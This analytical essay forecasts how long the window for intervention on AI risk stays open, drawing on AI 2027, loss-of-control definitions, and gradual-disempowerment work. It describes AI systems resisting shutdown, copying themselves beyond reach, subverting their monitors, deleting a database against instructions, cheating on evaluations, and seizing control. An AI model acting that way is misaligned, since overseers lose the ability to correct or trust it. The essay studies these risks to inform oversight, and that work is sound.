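The window could close very early if superintelligence did not need factories to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that superintelligence would speed up AI research 2,000-fold, which would fit about 115 years of human-only research into three weeks. A project that far ahead might disable its rivals' military networks, and perhaps their nuclear forces, before anyone else had built anything comparable. If so, the window would close within weeks.

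Military comparisons don't quite show that a lead of weeks would be decisive. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay that predicts superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon ever built, suggests that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technology was against Iraq in the Gulf War. Kokotajlo's shortest figure was about four months. A lead of weeks would be enough only if cyberattacks alone could be decisive, or if weapons research sped up nearly as much as AI research. The second assumption is doubtful because a new missile defence has to be tested against real missiles, and each test takes time.

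Other countries would also try to prevent the lead from growing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any major power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence by spying on the project and secretly damaging its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the power supply and cooling with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, the sabotage is meant to happen before the rival has superintelligence.

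Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree with the early-closing view about what superintelligence could do. They expect sabotage to keep the window open by delaying superintelligence, since an attack after it arrives might be hopeless. Their proposal therefore depends on how much warning rivals get. In the earlier reconstruction of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, superintelligence arrives 5.5 months after the superhuman AI researcher. If spies need three of those months to be sure what a project is doing, and leaders need two more to agree on an attack and carry it out, about two weeks remain before superintelligence arrives.

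According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the critic David Abecassis thinks the process could take only days to weeks, which would leave rivals no time to act. They reply that most forecasts put it at months to years, and that states could agree to act at an earlier warning sign if necessary. An earlier sign would give them more time but would be easier to dispute. It would be harder to justify bombing a project that had automated half of its research than one with a vast fleet of AI systems designing its own successors, which almost anyone would accept was dangerous.

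Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a threatened country has little reason to give up its project, because it would lose about as much by doing so as it would in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a country determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and might choose slower, less alarming methods. This is a decent reply for anyone who mainly wants to keep the window open, because a delay does that even when deterrence fails, but it is less reassuring about the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early, though they blame this risk on the race to superintelligence rather than on their proposal.

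Some of the disagreement can be tested. Military exercises could show whether AI can seize well-defended networks and hold them against people trying to retake them. If it can, the case that the window would close within weeks would be much stronger. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is weak evidence against this, since the company shut out about 700 agents by itself. The evidence is weak because better AI might do far better, and a company's servers are a poor proxy for a nuclear command system.

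For the industrial routes, the delays that Denain and Rivière measured help indicate how close a decisive advantage is. If AI-run projects still need six months to build a factory in China and still run short of reducers, an advantage that depends on robots is probably years away. It could come much sooner if AI redesigns the robots to avoid the scarce parts, or if new machines start working after one or two physical tests instead of dozens.

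Whether sabotage could cause a long delay depends on what outsiders can see. Hendrycks and Khoja propose checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Governments could test both on ordinary training runs now and measure how long an inspector takes to notice that a company has handed its research over to AI.

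## Closing the window when humans lose control

People could lose the ability to correct the outcome without anyone gaining a decisive advantage. Suppose AI systems run a country's power grid, payments and hospitals, and nobody can switch them off without killing thousands of people. A law banning those systems would change very little, even though the president still signs laws, the army still follows orders and no side dominates the others.

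The window could also be open when people seem to have lost control. If AI managed most large companies, for example, the window would still be open if shareholders could dismiss the AI managers and the companies could carry on without them. The case for closing the window at loss of control is that an intervention is useful only while it can change the outcome, and who seems to be in charge is a poor guide to whether it can.

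### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the date that matters for planning is the point of no return, when "we AI risk reducers" can no longer do much to lower the risk. That point could come years before an AI openly governs the world, and years before milestones such as the release of superhuman AGI.

In one of his examples, a company has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it isolated. Nobody knows how to align it (make its goals match what people want). Other developers will soon have their own versions, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. One of them will release an AI that people can oppose only with another unaligned AI. The released AI might take years to conquer the world, but people can no longer prevent that.

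The point of no return could come before the first superhuman AI exists. Suppose one company finishes the first superhuman AI on January 1, its closest rival is four months behind, and persuading the rival to stop would take six months. The rival would finish on May 1, so the persuasion would have to begin by November 1 of the previous year, two months before the first company finishes.

In Kokotajlo's second example, weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down, while safety research falls further behind. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the community working on the risk might also fragment.

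In either of these cases, the window could close before a superhuman coder arrives. If the point of no return came in September 2027 and the coder in March 2028, subtracting the dates would give a window of minus six months, which means that anyone who waited for the coder before acting would be too late.

These are sketches, and Kokotajlo doesn't say how likely each one is. The political examples are the easiest to doubt, because governments eventually restricted tobacco and leaded petrol despite well-funded opposition. But that took decades, and most of the takeoffs in earlier sections would be much too fast for such a slow response.

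A date by which people must *start* acting, such as November 1 in the example, already allows for the time their action takes, so a forecaster measuring the window shouldn't subtract that time again.

The closing date also depends on which group of people is meant. If the community of AI risk researchers collapsed, the window would close for them, but perhaps not for the US Congress or the Chinese government. The window as a whole closes only when the last group able to change the outcome loses that ability.

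The ability itself is a difference between two risks:

ability to reduce risk = risk if nobody acts − risk if people make their best attempt

Suppose the risk is 40% today and the best attempt would cut it to 25%, a reduction of 15 percentage points. If the figures were 80% and 78% two years later, the reduction would be only 2 points, and most people would say the point of no return had passed. But the reduction would also be small if the danger had gone away and the risk was only 1%. So a small reduction marks the point of no return only while the bad outcome is still likely.

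### What counts as losing control

The moment when people lose control of an AI system is hard to identify because official definitions disagree about what losing control means. In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared two definitions that large groups of experts had developed together. In the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the risk comes from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the 2025 International AI Safety Report, AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

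Stix and colleagues noted that the second wording left it unclear whether control is lost if people could regain it, but only with great difficulty. Under the current definition, control is lost when regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible.

The two definitions can give dates that are years apart. By late 2025, an AI coding system had deleted a company's live database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator had bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Read literally, the EU wording covers both cases because the users couldn't reliably direct the AI, but the International AI Safety Report's definition covers neither because people easily regained control.

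Under the literal reading, the deletion of a database would already have closed the window by 2025. Stix and colleagues reject that reading. The EU code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the European market, and neither incident came close to having such an impact.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (September 2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also defined loss of control broadly. Under its definition, people have lost control of an AI that acts on its own if they can't count on being able to steer it, limit what it does or shut it down. OpenAI's agents arguably met this definition when they broke into Hugging Face that summer, but they didn't meet the narrower one, because OpenAI was able to stop its tests. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio,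 called such incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control.

### Grading the loss

Stix and colleagues propose grades of loss of control instead of a single definition. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They graded these by severity (how many people are harmed and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

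- *Deviation* causes limited harm and is easy to contain. The deleted database is an example.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded loss of control and four were strict loss of control. Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. They based this on a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation.

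These grades help officials decide which dangers deserve attention, but they don't mark when the window closes. The window is still open during a bounded loss of control, because people can still contain it. It has already closed by the time of extinction, because the last chance to prevent extinction comes earlier.

The method also measures persistence poorly, and persistence is the more important of the two measures for intervention. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, though they accept that the two aren't always equivalent. Suppose an AI copied itself onto thousands of computers, where nobody could remove it, and then did nothing for a year. The cost would be low, so the AI would score low on persistence, even though people might already have lost control of it for good. The time needed to shut down every copy would be a better measure.

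Apart from the $1.4 billion line, the definitions don't come with tests, but their wording suggests what people would have to observe.

| Closing milestone | What would show that it had happened | Could people still recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in the EU code | Authorised staff repeatedly tell the AI to change course or shut down, and it often doesn't | Often |
| Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report | Every practical way to stop the AI has failed, and any that remain would be extremely costly | At extreme cost, if at all |
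| Bounded loss of control | Damage passes about $1.4 billion, and people struggle to contain the AI | Yes, perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Humanity is extinct, or has suffered some other permanent catastrophe | No |
| Point of no return | The best available plans would hardly reduce a large risk | Very unlikely |

Only the first of these would be fairly easy to observe in time, and people are also most likely to recover from it. The second depends on what specialists know, and they might miss a way to stop the AI or believe in one that doesn't work. An extinction could not be recorded afterwards, because nobody would be left to do it.

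### Losing influence without a closing event

Each of these milestones depends on an event that people could in principle date. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for humans to lose control that may involve no such event, because it doesn't require an AI to seize power or suddenly become far more capable.

They argue that people influence society by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions need them. Binder's argument covers taxpayers and soldiers, but institutions also need workers and customers. If AI does more of that work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve their interests.

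The losses can reinforce each other. For example, companies that earn most of their money from AI could lobby for laws that let AI replace more people. AI-generated media could then make the change seem normal. Each step might be legal and even popular, and elections could continue throughout.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people might become richer while AI gains a growing share of the influence over society. Under absolute disempowerment, they might struggle to meet their basic needs. Using absolute rather than relative disempowerment as the closing milestone could make the window much longer, but people might lose the power to change course well before they struggle to meet those needs.

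Other accounts of gradual loss do have a closing event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. That event would be easy to date, but it would probably give a late closing date, because society would already have spent years becoming too weak to withstand it.

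If influence drains away steadily, a forecaster has to choose a threshold, and that choice sets the date. Suppose people make 90% of society's important decisions at the start of 2027, and their share falls by ten percentage points a year. If the window closes when the share falls below 50%, it lasts four years. If it closes at 20%, it lasts seven. Nothing special happens in either year. For a steady decline, the effect of moving the threshold is:

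change in window = change in threshold ÷ rate of decline

Lowering the level of human control at which the window counts as closed by 30 points keeps it open three years longer if control falls by ten points a year, but only three days longer if it falls by ten points a day. The choice of threshold therefore matters little in a sudden takeover. In a gradual one, an estimate of "seven years" may depend more on the forecaster's threshold than on AI.

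The closing date also depends on the starting level. A forecaster in 2027 might define the window as closing when people have half the influence they have "today", which would be a share of 45%, reached in mid-2031. A forecaster who used the same rule in 2029 would start from 70%, so the window would close at 35%, in mid-2032. The closing date would move back a year even though influence had declined exactly as expected. Kokotajlo raises the possibility that a gradual loss of control began years ago, in which case today's level is already reduced.

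No one can measure the share of important decisions that people make, so any estimate would need a substitute measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as the share of income that goes to workers and the share of economic output that comes from AI. Both are useful warning signs, but neither is the same as influence. People could stop working, live on dividends from AI companies and still vote to restrict them. They could also keep their jobs while AI systems made every decision that mattered. Kulveit and colleagues leave locating the thresholds or tipping points to future research.

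### Whether anyone could know in time

One objection is that people can identify a point of no return only afterwards, when it is too late to act on it. They may not be able to identify it even then, because they would need to know whether an action nobody took would have worked. Historians still argue about when the First World War became unavoidable, even with the full record available.

The date also depends on the intervention. Suppose an AI copies itself from its company's data centre to another one in March, and copies reach other countries in June. Before March, the company can end the danger by shutting down its own data centre. A government could still end it before June by cutting power to every large data centre in the country. The point of no return is therefore in March if only the company can act and in June if the government can too. It might be later still if several governments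 had agreed beforehand to act together, so the date depends partly on what people have prepared.

The objection shows that the point of no return would make a poor alarm, but people often act sensibly before a deadline without knowing when it will come. A surgeon doesn't know the day on which a growing tumour will become inoperable, and that uncertainty is a reason to operate soon. Kokotajlo similarly uses the point of no return to give career advice to people who want to reduce AI risk. If there is a fair chance that it is five years away, a plan that takes ten years to produce results is much less useful.

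People can also watch for conditions that precede a loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that humans would lose control gradually, and recommends monitoring early indicators. Corrective measures are ineffective by Level 5 of the paper's scale, so a government would want to respond at a lower level.

Stix and colleagues describe one such condition, a "state of vulnerability". AI systems reach it when they have, or could get without help, enough resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. The trigger might be an AI with harmful goals or an ordinary malfunction. An inspector could check much of this in advance, for example by listing which AI systems can move money, rent computers or change their own monitoring. People could then take some of those permissions away, so the state of vulnerability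 is a good reason to act but not a closing milestone.

It would be harder to find out whether an AI could gain access that nobody had given it. Inspectors might also reassure people too easily. The UN panel warns that stopping the 2026 incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable systems, which may be better at hiding what they do.

### Losing control more than once

Another objection is that people can regain control. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues discuss, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals, ports and other infrastructure slow drastically. The AI resists removal, but people eventually take the systems offline and begin a slow recovery. They had no clear path to regaining control at first, so a forecaster might have closed the window at the lockout, which would have been too early.

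In a related criticism, *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual disempowerment scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the resistance it would provoke. People who lose their jobs and influence might organise, strike or elect governments that restrict AI. The trend could then branch, reverse or suddenly jump. The expectation of very powerful AI might also cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the AI exists.

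This is a good reason to distrust smooth curves like the ten-point annual decline above, but a weaker reason for optimism, because conflict can also speed up the loss of control. For example, a government facing riots over unemployment might hand more of its policing to AI.

If humans can regain control after losing it, the window for intervention may close and reopen several times. Only the last closing is a point of no return. But nobody living through an earlier closing would know that the window would reopen, so it would be unwise to wait for another chance.

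### A chance that falls over time

A forecaster can answer both objections by replacing the single closing date with an estimate of the chance that an attempt to restore control would succeed if it took effect at a given time. That chance can be high at first and fall as AI systems spread, improve and become harder to replace.

Suppose the chance is 80% at the start and halves every six months. After *t* months it is:

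chance of success = 80% × 2^(−*t*/6)

It falls to 40% after six months, 20% after a year and 10% after a year and a half. A forecaster who still wanted a closing date could choose any level on this curve. That choice could affect whether the imaginary government from earlier sections, which needs ten months to notice the danger and act, would act before the window closed.

| Window closes when the chance falls to | Length of window | Government that needs ten months |
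|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 months | 6 months late |
| 10% | 18 months | 8 months to spare |
| 1% | 38 months | 28 months to spare |

The government's chance of success is about 25% in every row, which is less than a third of its original chance. Saying that it has eight months to spare hides this loss, while calling it six months late makes its attempt sound pointless, even though a 25% chance of averting a catastrophe is well worth taking.

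The curve also shows how much preparation would help. If the government planned in advance and needed only four months, its chance would rise from 25% to 50%. Readers can make this comparison without knowing the point of no return, or even agreeing that there is one.

A rising curve can represent humans regaining control. Suppose the chance has fallen to 20% after a year, when a frightening incident persuades several governments to cooperate, which raises the chance to 60%. It then starts halving every six months again. If the window is open whenever the chance is at least 50%, it is open for the first 4.1 months and again for about a month and a half after the incident. Forecasters could report a window of 4.1 months if they count only the first period, 5.6 months if they add the two periods, or 13.6 months if they count from the start to the final closing.

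This method's weakness is that nobody can measure the whole curve. Companies and governments could estimate its starting level with drills, in which staff try to shut down every copy of an AI while specialists try to keep some running. Repeating the drill with each new model would show whether shutdown was getting harder. But an AI trying to stay in control might behave differently in a drill, and the later part of the curve concerns systems that don't exist yet, for which the forecaster would have to rely on judgement.

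Forecasters would also have to agree on what counts as success. Suppose people could stop an AI only by turning off a country's computer networks for a month. A forecaster who counted that as restoring control might put the chance of success at 60%, while one who considered the damage unacceptable might put it at 10%. Their estimates could differ this much even if they agreed completely about what the AI can do and what people could do to stop it.

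## One scenario measured between different milestones

Two forecasters who report windows of different lengths may disagree about AI, or they may only be measuring between different events. Measuring between different milestones in a single scenario shows how much the choice of milestones alone changes the length of the window. *AI 2027* works well for this because it gives a month for most of its main events. It also describes a single future, so the time between two events is the difference between their dates, which isn't generally true of median forecasts.

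The scenario dates from April 2025 and is not a current forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication, but they kept the scenario in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

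### The events and their dates

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company with a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. In early 2026 AI makes its research on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as people could manage alone. By January 2027 a model called Agent-2 has raised that to three times. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, and only an inner circle at the company, a few dozen US officials and many Chinese spies know its full abilities. In February OpenBrain presents the model to the National Security Council and the Department of Defense, and China steals it the same month.

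The superhuman coder, Agent-3, arrives in March 2027 and raises the speed-up to 4x. By May the President's advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what that means. By June the speed-up is 10x, and most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully, though losing all of them would still halve the pace. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public.

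In August the speed-up reaches 25-fold and the White House realises that an intelligence explosion is under way. Officials ask for plans to attack Chinese data centres and for an emergency shutdown system at American ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues also list the superhuman AI researcher as an August milestone, although Agent-4, the system that fits the description, doesn't appear in the story until September. The tables below use August.

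In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo with evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 is a superintelligent AI researcher by November and generally superintelligent by December.

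In 2028, Agent-5 spreads through the US government and armed forces. America and China both build robot factories, and by the end of the year they produce a million robots a month. In 2029, the two countries' AI systems, neither of them loyal to people, arrange a peace deal that replaces both systems with a joint successor called Consensus-1. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

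### Dating the point of no return

The best date for the point of no return is December 2027, which the race ending calls "probably the last month" in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the scenario, Lifland also put it in late 2027. Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup that December, but people could probably still switch it off.

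The window arguably closes in October, when the committee's vote leaves OpenBrain's safety team with no one to appeal to and Agent-4 free to build its successor. It can't close before the vote, at least in principle, because the scenario's other ending starts from the same meeting and leaves humans in control. But that ending depends on luck. Lifland said the team had tried to write a version in which a slowdown worked even if solving alignment took longer than a few months, but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. A forecaster who wanted more than a lucky chance might therefore date the closing as early as February, when China steals Agent-2 and stopping OpenBrain alone is no longer enough.

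December still seems the better choice for the window as a whole, because the government could also have acted, by overruling the committee and cutting the power to OpenBrain's data centres.

Someone could also argue for a much later date, because in 2028 Agent-5 still relies on people to build its factories, directing them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Until then, people might be able to withhold labour and electricity from it. But nobody in a position to do this would want to. By mid-2028 officials almost always accept Agent-5's advice, and it has completely subverted the system meant to monitor it.

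### Dating a decisive advantage

The date of a decisive advantage depends on who is supposed to hold it. Agent-5 doesn't have one in December 2027, when people could still turn it off. It is much stronger by mid-2028, but China also has a superhuman AI and is rapidly arming. The two systems compromise to avoid a fight, which suggests that neither could be sure of an easy victory. Consensus-1 is the first system without a rival, so a single AI gains a decisive advantage in 2029. The story doesn't give the month, so the table below uses June.

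If the milestone is when AI systems together could overpower humanity, the date moves to about the end of 2028, when both countries' armed forces depend on AI and robot production is enormous. That would shorten every window in the decisive-advantage column by about six months. If the milestone is when the United States dominates China, there might be no date. In November 2027 China's leader fears that American AI could soon bring down his government, but no such attempt occurs.

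### Windows from minus 2 to 52 months

The table counts "early 2026" as February and "mid-2030" as June. All its figures are in months.

| Window opens | Superhuman AI researcher (Aug 2027) | Superintelligence and point of no return (Dec 2027) | Decisive advantage (mid-2029) | Visible takeover (mid-2030) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research 1.5 times as fast (early 2026) | 18 | 22 | 40 | 52 |
| US government sees Agent-2 (Feb 2027) | 6 | 10 | 28 | 40 |
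| Superhuman coder (Mar 2027) | 5 | 9 | 27 | 39 |
| White House grasps the explosion (Aug 2027) | 0 | 4 | 22 | 34 |
| Memo leaks to the public (Oct 2027) | −2 | 2 | 20 | 32 |

A forecaster who chose the superhuman coder and the visible takeover could truthfully say that people had more than three years, but for the last 30 of those 39 months they could do almost nothing. Lifland explained that the AI waits because it already has control and is making sure it can survive alone, but he added that the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing of the attack. If Consensus-1 had attacked a year earlier, the figures in the last column would fall by 12 months, and people's chance of preventing the disaster would be the same.

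The minus 2 in the bottom row means that the superhuman researcher existed two months before the public heard about the memo. Anyone who planned to wait for public alarm and then prevent such an AI would have been too late. Some US officials had known about OpenBrain's AI since at least February, but America's allies learned of it later. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but the agreement counted only external releases as deployment, so the British government was still uninformed in May. In August the White House gave Britain and its other closest allies useful information and limited access to Agent-3.

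The choice of public event can also change the sign. If the window opens when OpenBrain announces AGI in July, the public has one month, instead of minus two, before the superhuman researcher arrives. July is a reasonable choice because everyone then knew that something big was happening. But the evidence that the AI was working against its makers came out only in October, and that evidence led Congress to issue subpoenas and foreign leaders to demand a pause.

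The size of a negative window shows how much earlier the news would have had to come, so rounding it up to zero would lose that information. The hypothetical government from earlier sections needs four months to notice a danger and six to act on it. The leak reveals the danger, so the government needs only the six months to act. Starting in October 2027, it would finish in April 2028, eight months after the superhuman researcher and four months after the point of no return. It would have needed the leak by February 2027 to prevent the researcher, or by June to finish before the point of no return.

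The characters in the story act faster than that. The White House sets up its committee within the month, and OpenBrain would have stopped using Agent-4 if two members had voted the other way. Two months is long enough for them to make a decision that matters. The argument against stopping is that DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, is only two months behind.

### How much each end matters

Among the capability milestones, the choice of opening milestone affects the window's length more than the choice of closing milestone. Opening the window at the first 1.5-fold speed-up instead of at the superhuman coder adds 13 months. Closing it at superintelligence instead of at the superhuman researcher adds only four months, even though far more research happens in those four months.

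The stage-length formula from the reconstruction of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast shows why. Their forecast starts at the superhuman coder, with a speed-up of 5. Suppose that an earlier stage, in which the speed-up rises from 1.5 to 5, contains two human-only years of work. It would last:

2 × (1/1.5 − 1/5) ÷ ln(5/1.5) = 0.78 years, or 9.3 months

The three later stages together contain 118 years of work at a human-only pace and take 10.3 months. The early stage would therefore contain less than 2% of the total work but take almost half of the total time.

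The two years are a reasonable assumption. In the story, the speed-up rises from 1.5 to 4 over 13 months. If the rise is exponential, OpenBrain does research in that time that would take humans alone about 2.8 years.

The effect comes from how long it takes to do the work that humans alone would do in a year. This takes eight months at a speed-up of 1.5, about ten weeks at 5, two weeks at 25, and less than four and a half hours at 2,000. Adding decades of research to the end of a takeoff therefore hardly changes its length, while adding one year of research at the start lengthens the window by most of a year.

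Small disagreements about when the window opens therefore change its estimated length considerably. Opening it at a speed-up of 2 instead of 1.5 would shorten the early stage by 3.3 months. Leaving out the whole last stage, from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, would shorten the window by only 1.9 months, even though that stage contains 95 years of human-only work.

Nobody can currently measure the difference between 1.5 and 2 with much confidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists some of the evidence on how much AI speeds up coding, which is only one part of research. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, the average answer was 4. Lifland's interviewer, Daniel Filan, said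 METR was still trying to measure the effect but could no longer do so properly, because people don't want to give up AI long enough for the comparison.

### When the closing matters more

The opening has this much influence only if the later stages are about as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians. If the last stage contained about 460 human-only years instead of 95, it would take as long as the assumed early stage, and 460 is well within their very wide range. The middle stage, from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, would need about 50 human-only years instead of 19 to take that long, and its range extends to 380.

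The pattern also depends on the closing event coming sooner as research speeds up, which a physical takeover might not do. In the scenario, research is thousands of times faster by 2028, but robots still have to build factories, and the robot economy would take about a year to double if it couldn't trade with people. It takes 30 months to get from superintelligence to the visible takeover, compared with 22 months from the first 1.5-fold speed-up to superintelligence. Across the whole table, changing the opening milestone can alter a window by up to 20 months, and changing the closing milestone can alter it by up to 34.

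The choice of a political event as the window's close can change the estimate just as much, even if the technology stays the same. If the window opens with the superhuman coder and closes when OpenBrain's committee makes its decision, it lasts seven months. If the President could still reverse that decision until December, it lasts nine. If China's theft in February had already made a slowdown hopeless, the window's length is minus one month, because the theft came a month before the coder.

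In a scenario like this one, a forecaster who says the window closes when AI reaches a certain capability should take the most care in estimating when it opens. If the window closes at a milestone such as "the AI can survive without us", an error of a few months in the opening date may hardly matter, and the forecaster would learn more by studying factories.

### The same comparison in a slower takeoff

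The simplest way to slow the scenario is to stretch every interval equally. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. If the same slowdown applied throughout the takeoff, the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence would grow from 9 months to 12. The choice of opening milestone would still change the estimate more than the choice of closing milestone, because both effects would grow by a third.

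Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. At those extremes, the nine months would become almost four years or less than two months. A slower takeoff wouldn't necessarily give the public a positive window. If the leak were delayed in proportion, the public's window would go from minus 2 months to minus 10 in the slowest case. But a leak depends more on a worried employee than on the speed of research, so it might come earlier relative to AI progress.

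More realistically, a slower takeoff would accelerate less. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, compared with about 0.7 times in the forecast behind *AI 2027*. That difference changes the length of the window. With median inputs, the model also put the superhuman coder in December 2031, nearly five years later than the scenario did, but a later start doesn't change the window's length by itself.

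If the first doubling takes one unit of time and the ratio is *b*, then *n* doublings take:

(1 − *b*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *b*)

Going from a speed-up of 1.5 to 5 takes about 1.7 doublings, and going from 5 to 2,000 takes another 8.6.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time from 1.5 to 5 | Time from 5 to 2,000 | Early part's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long | 1.5 | 1.7 | 47% |
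| The same length | 1.7 | 8.6 | 17% |
| 1.2 times as long | 1.9 | 26.3 | 7% |

The share in the top row closely matches the one from the stage-length formula, but this is partly luck, because the two human-only years were only an assumption. In the bottom row, by contrast, most of the window lies after the superhuman coder, and the choice of closing milestone matters far more than the choice of opening milestone.

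The 7% is probably too low for the new model. The ratio of 1.2 describes progress after AI has fully automated research, so applying it from a speed-up of 1.5 onward is questionable. It also leaves out better coding and a growing supply of chips. Still, the table shows that the opening matters most because the takeoff accelerates sharply. Without that acceleration, the opening might not matter most.

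Lifland's own forecast, given in the interview, fits this. The median time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with a one in five chance of more than about ten. Adding the same 9.3-month early stage would lengthen the two-year window by about 39% and the ten-year one by less than 8%. If progress were that slow, the early stage might well be longer too. But the model has smaller speed-ups before the superhuman coder, so a 1.5-fold speed-up might also come closer to the coder's arrival, which would shorten the early stage.

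A ten-year takeoff could also change the order of events. In *AI 2027*, the robots come after superintelligence because there is no time to build them earlier. In a slower takeoff, companies could spend years building robots and automated factories while AI is still improving, so a physical takeover might follow superintelligence within months.

Lifland finds slow takeoffs less pressing because people can do something about them later. This is reasonable if the window for intervention stays open until superintelligence, but it could close earlier for political reasons. If, in the third year of a ten-year takeoff, AI companies became too rich and influential to regulate, a forecaster who assumed the window stayed open until superintelligence would overstate its length by seven years.

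## Why ambiguous milestones make published figures hard to compare

*AI 2027* identifies its superhuman coder and gives the month it arrives. In reality, nobody announces that a milestone has passed. Forecasters have to compare a definition with whatever companies and outside testers publish, and they can reach different dates from the same evidence.

### Whether a superhuman coder exists in December 2026

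Only an AI company could test whether its agents meet Kokotajlo and Lifland's 30-fold requirements for number and speed, so everyone else has to rely on indirect evidence.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. But AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which coding agents produced more code but not more shipped software, because human review became the bottleneck. If Anthropic has the same problem, the eightfold figure exaggerates how much faster its work gets done.

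METR's latest results are mixed too. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". AI kept improving exponentially on some kinds of task but was weaker on work that needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

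These failures don't rule out a superhuman coder, because the definition of that milestone leaves out thinking up experiments. They are better evidence against a superhuman AI researcher, which has to do every part of the research.

The time horizon (the length of task an AI completes half the time) is a poor guide to the date. The website Understanding AI notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even less reliable, because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists three results from June for that model, which vary with how METR scored the cheating. METR considered none of them robust.

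A rough calculation shows how much the scoring could change an opening date. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, according to the AI Futures Project. The calculation is based on a 2,000-hour working year and the assumption that the horizon keeps doubling every four months, as it did on METR's earlier plot.

| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon, June 2026 | Doublings needed to reach a year | Date reached |
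|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 7.5 | December 2028 |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 4.8 | February 2028 |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Under 2.9 | June 2027 or earlier |

The dates are a year and a half apart for the same model on the same day. Kokotajlo's old three-year requirement would move each date about six months later. The choice of tasks matters nearly as much as the scoring. Redwood Research's factor of 20 between easily checked tasks and METR's suite amounts to another 4.3 doublings, or 17 months.

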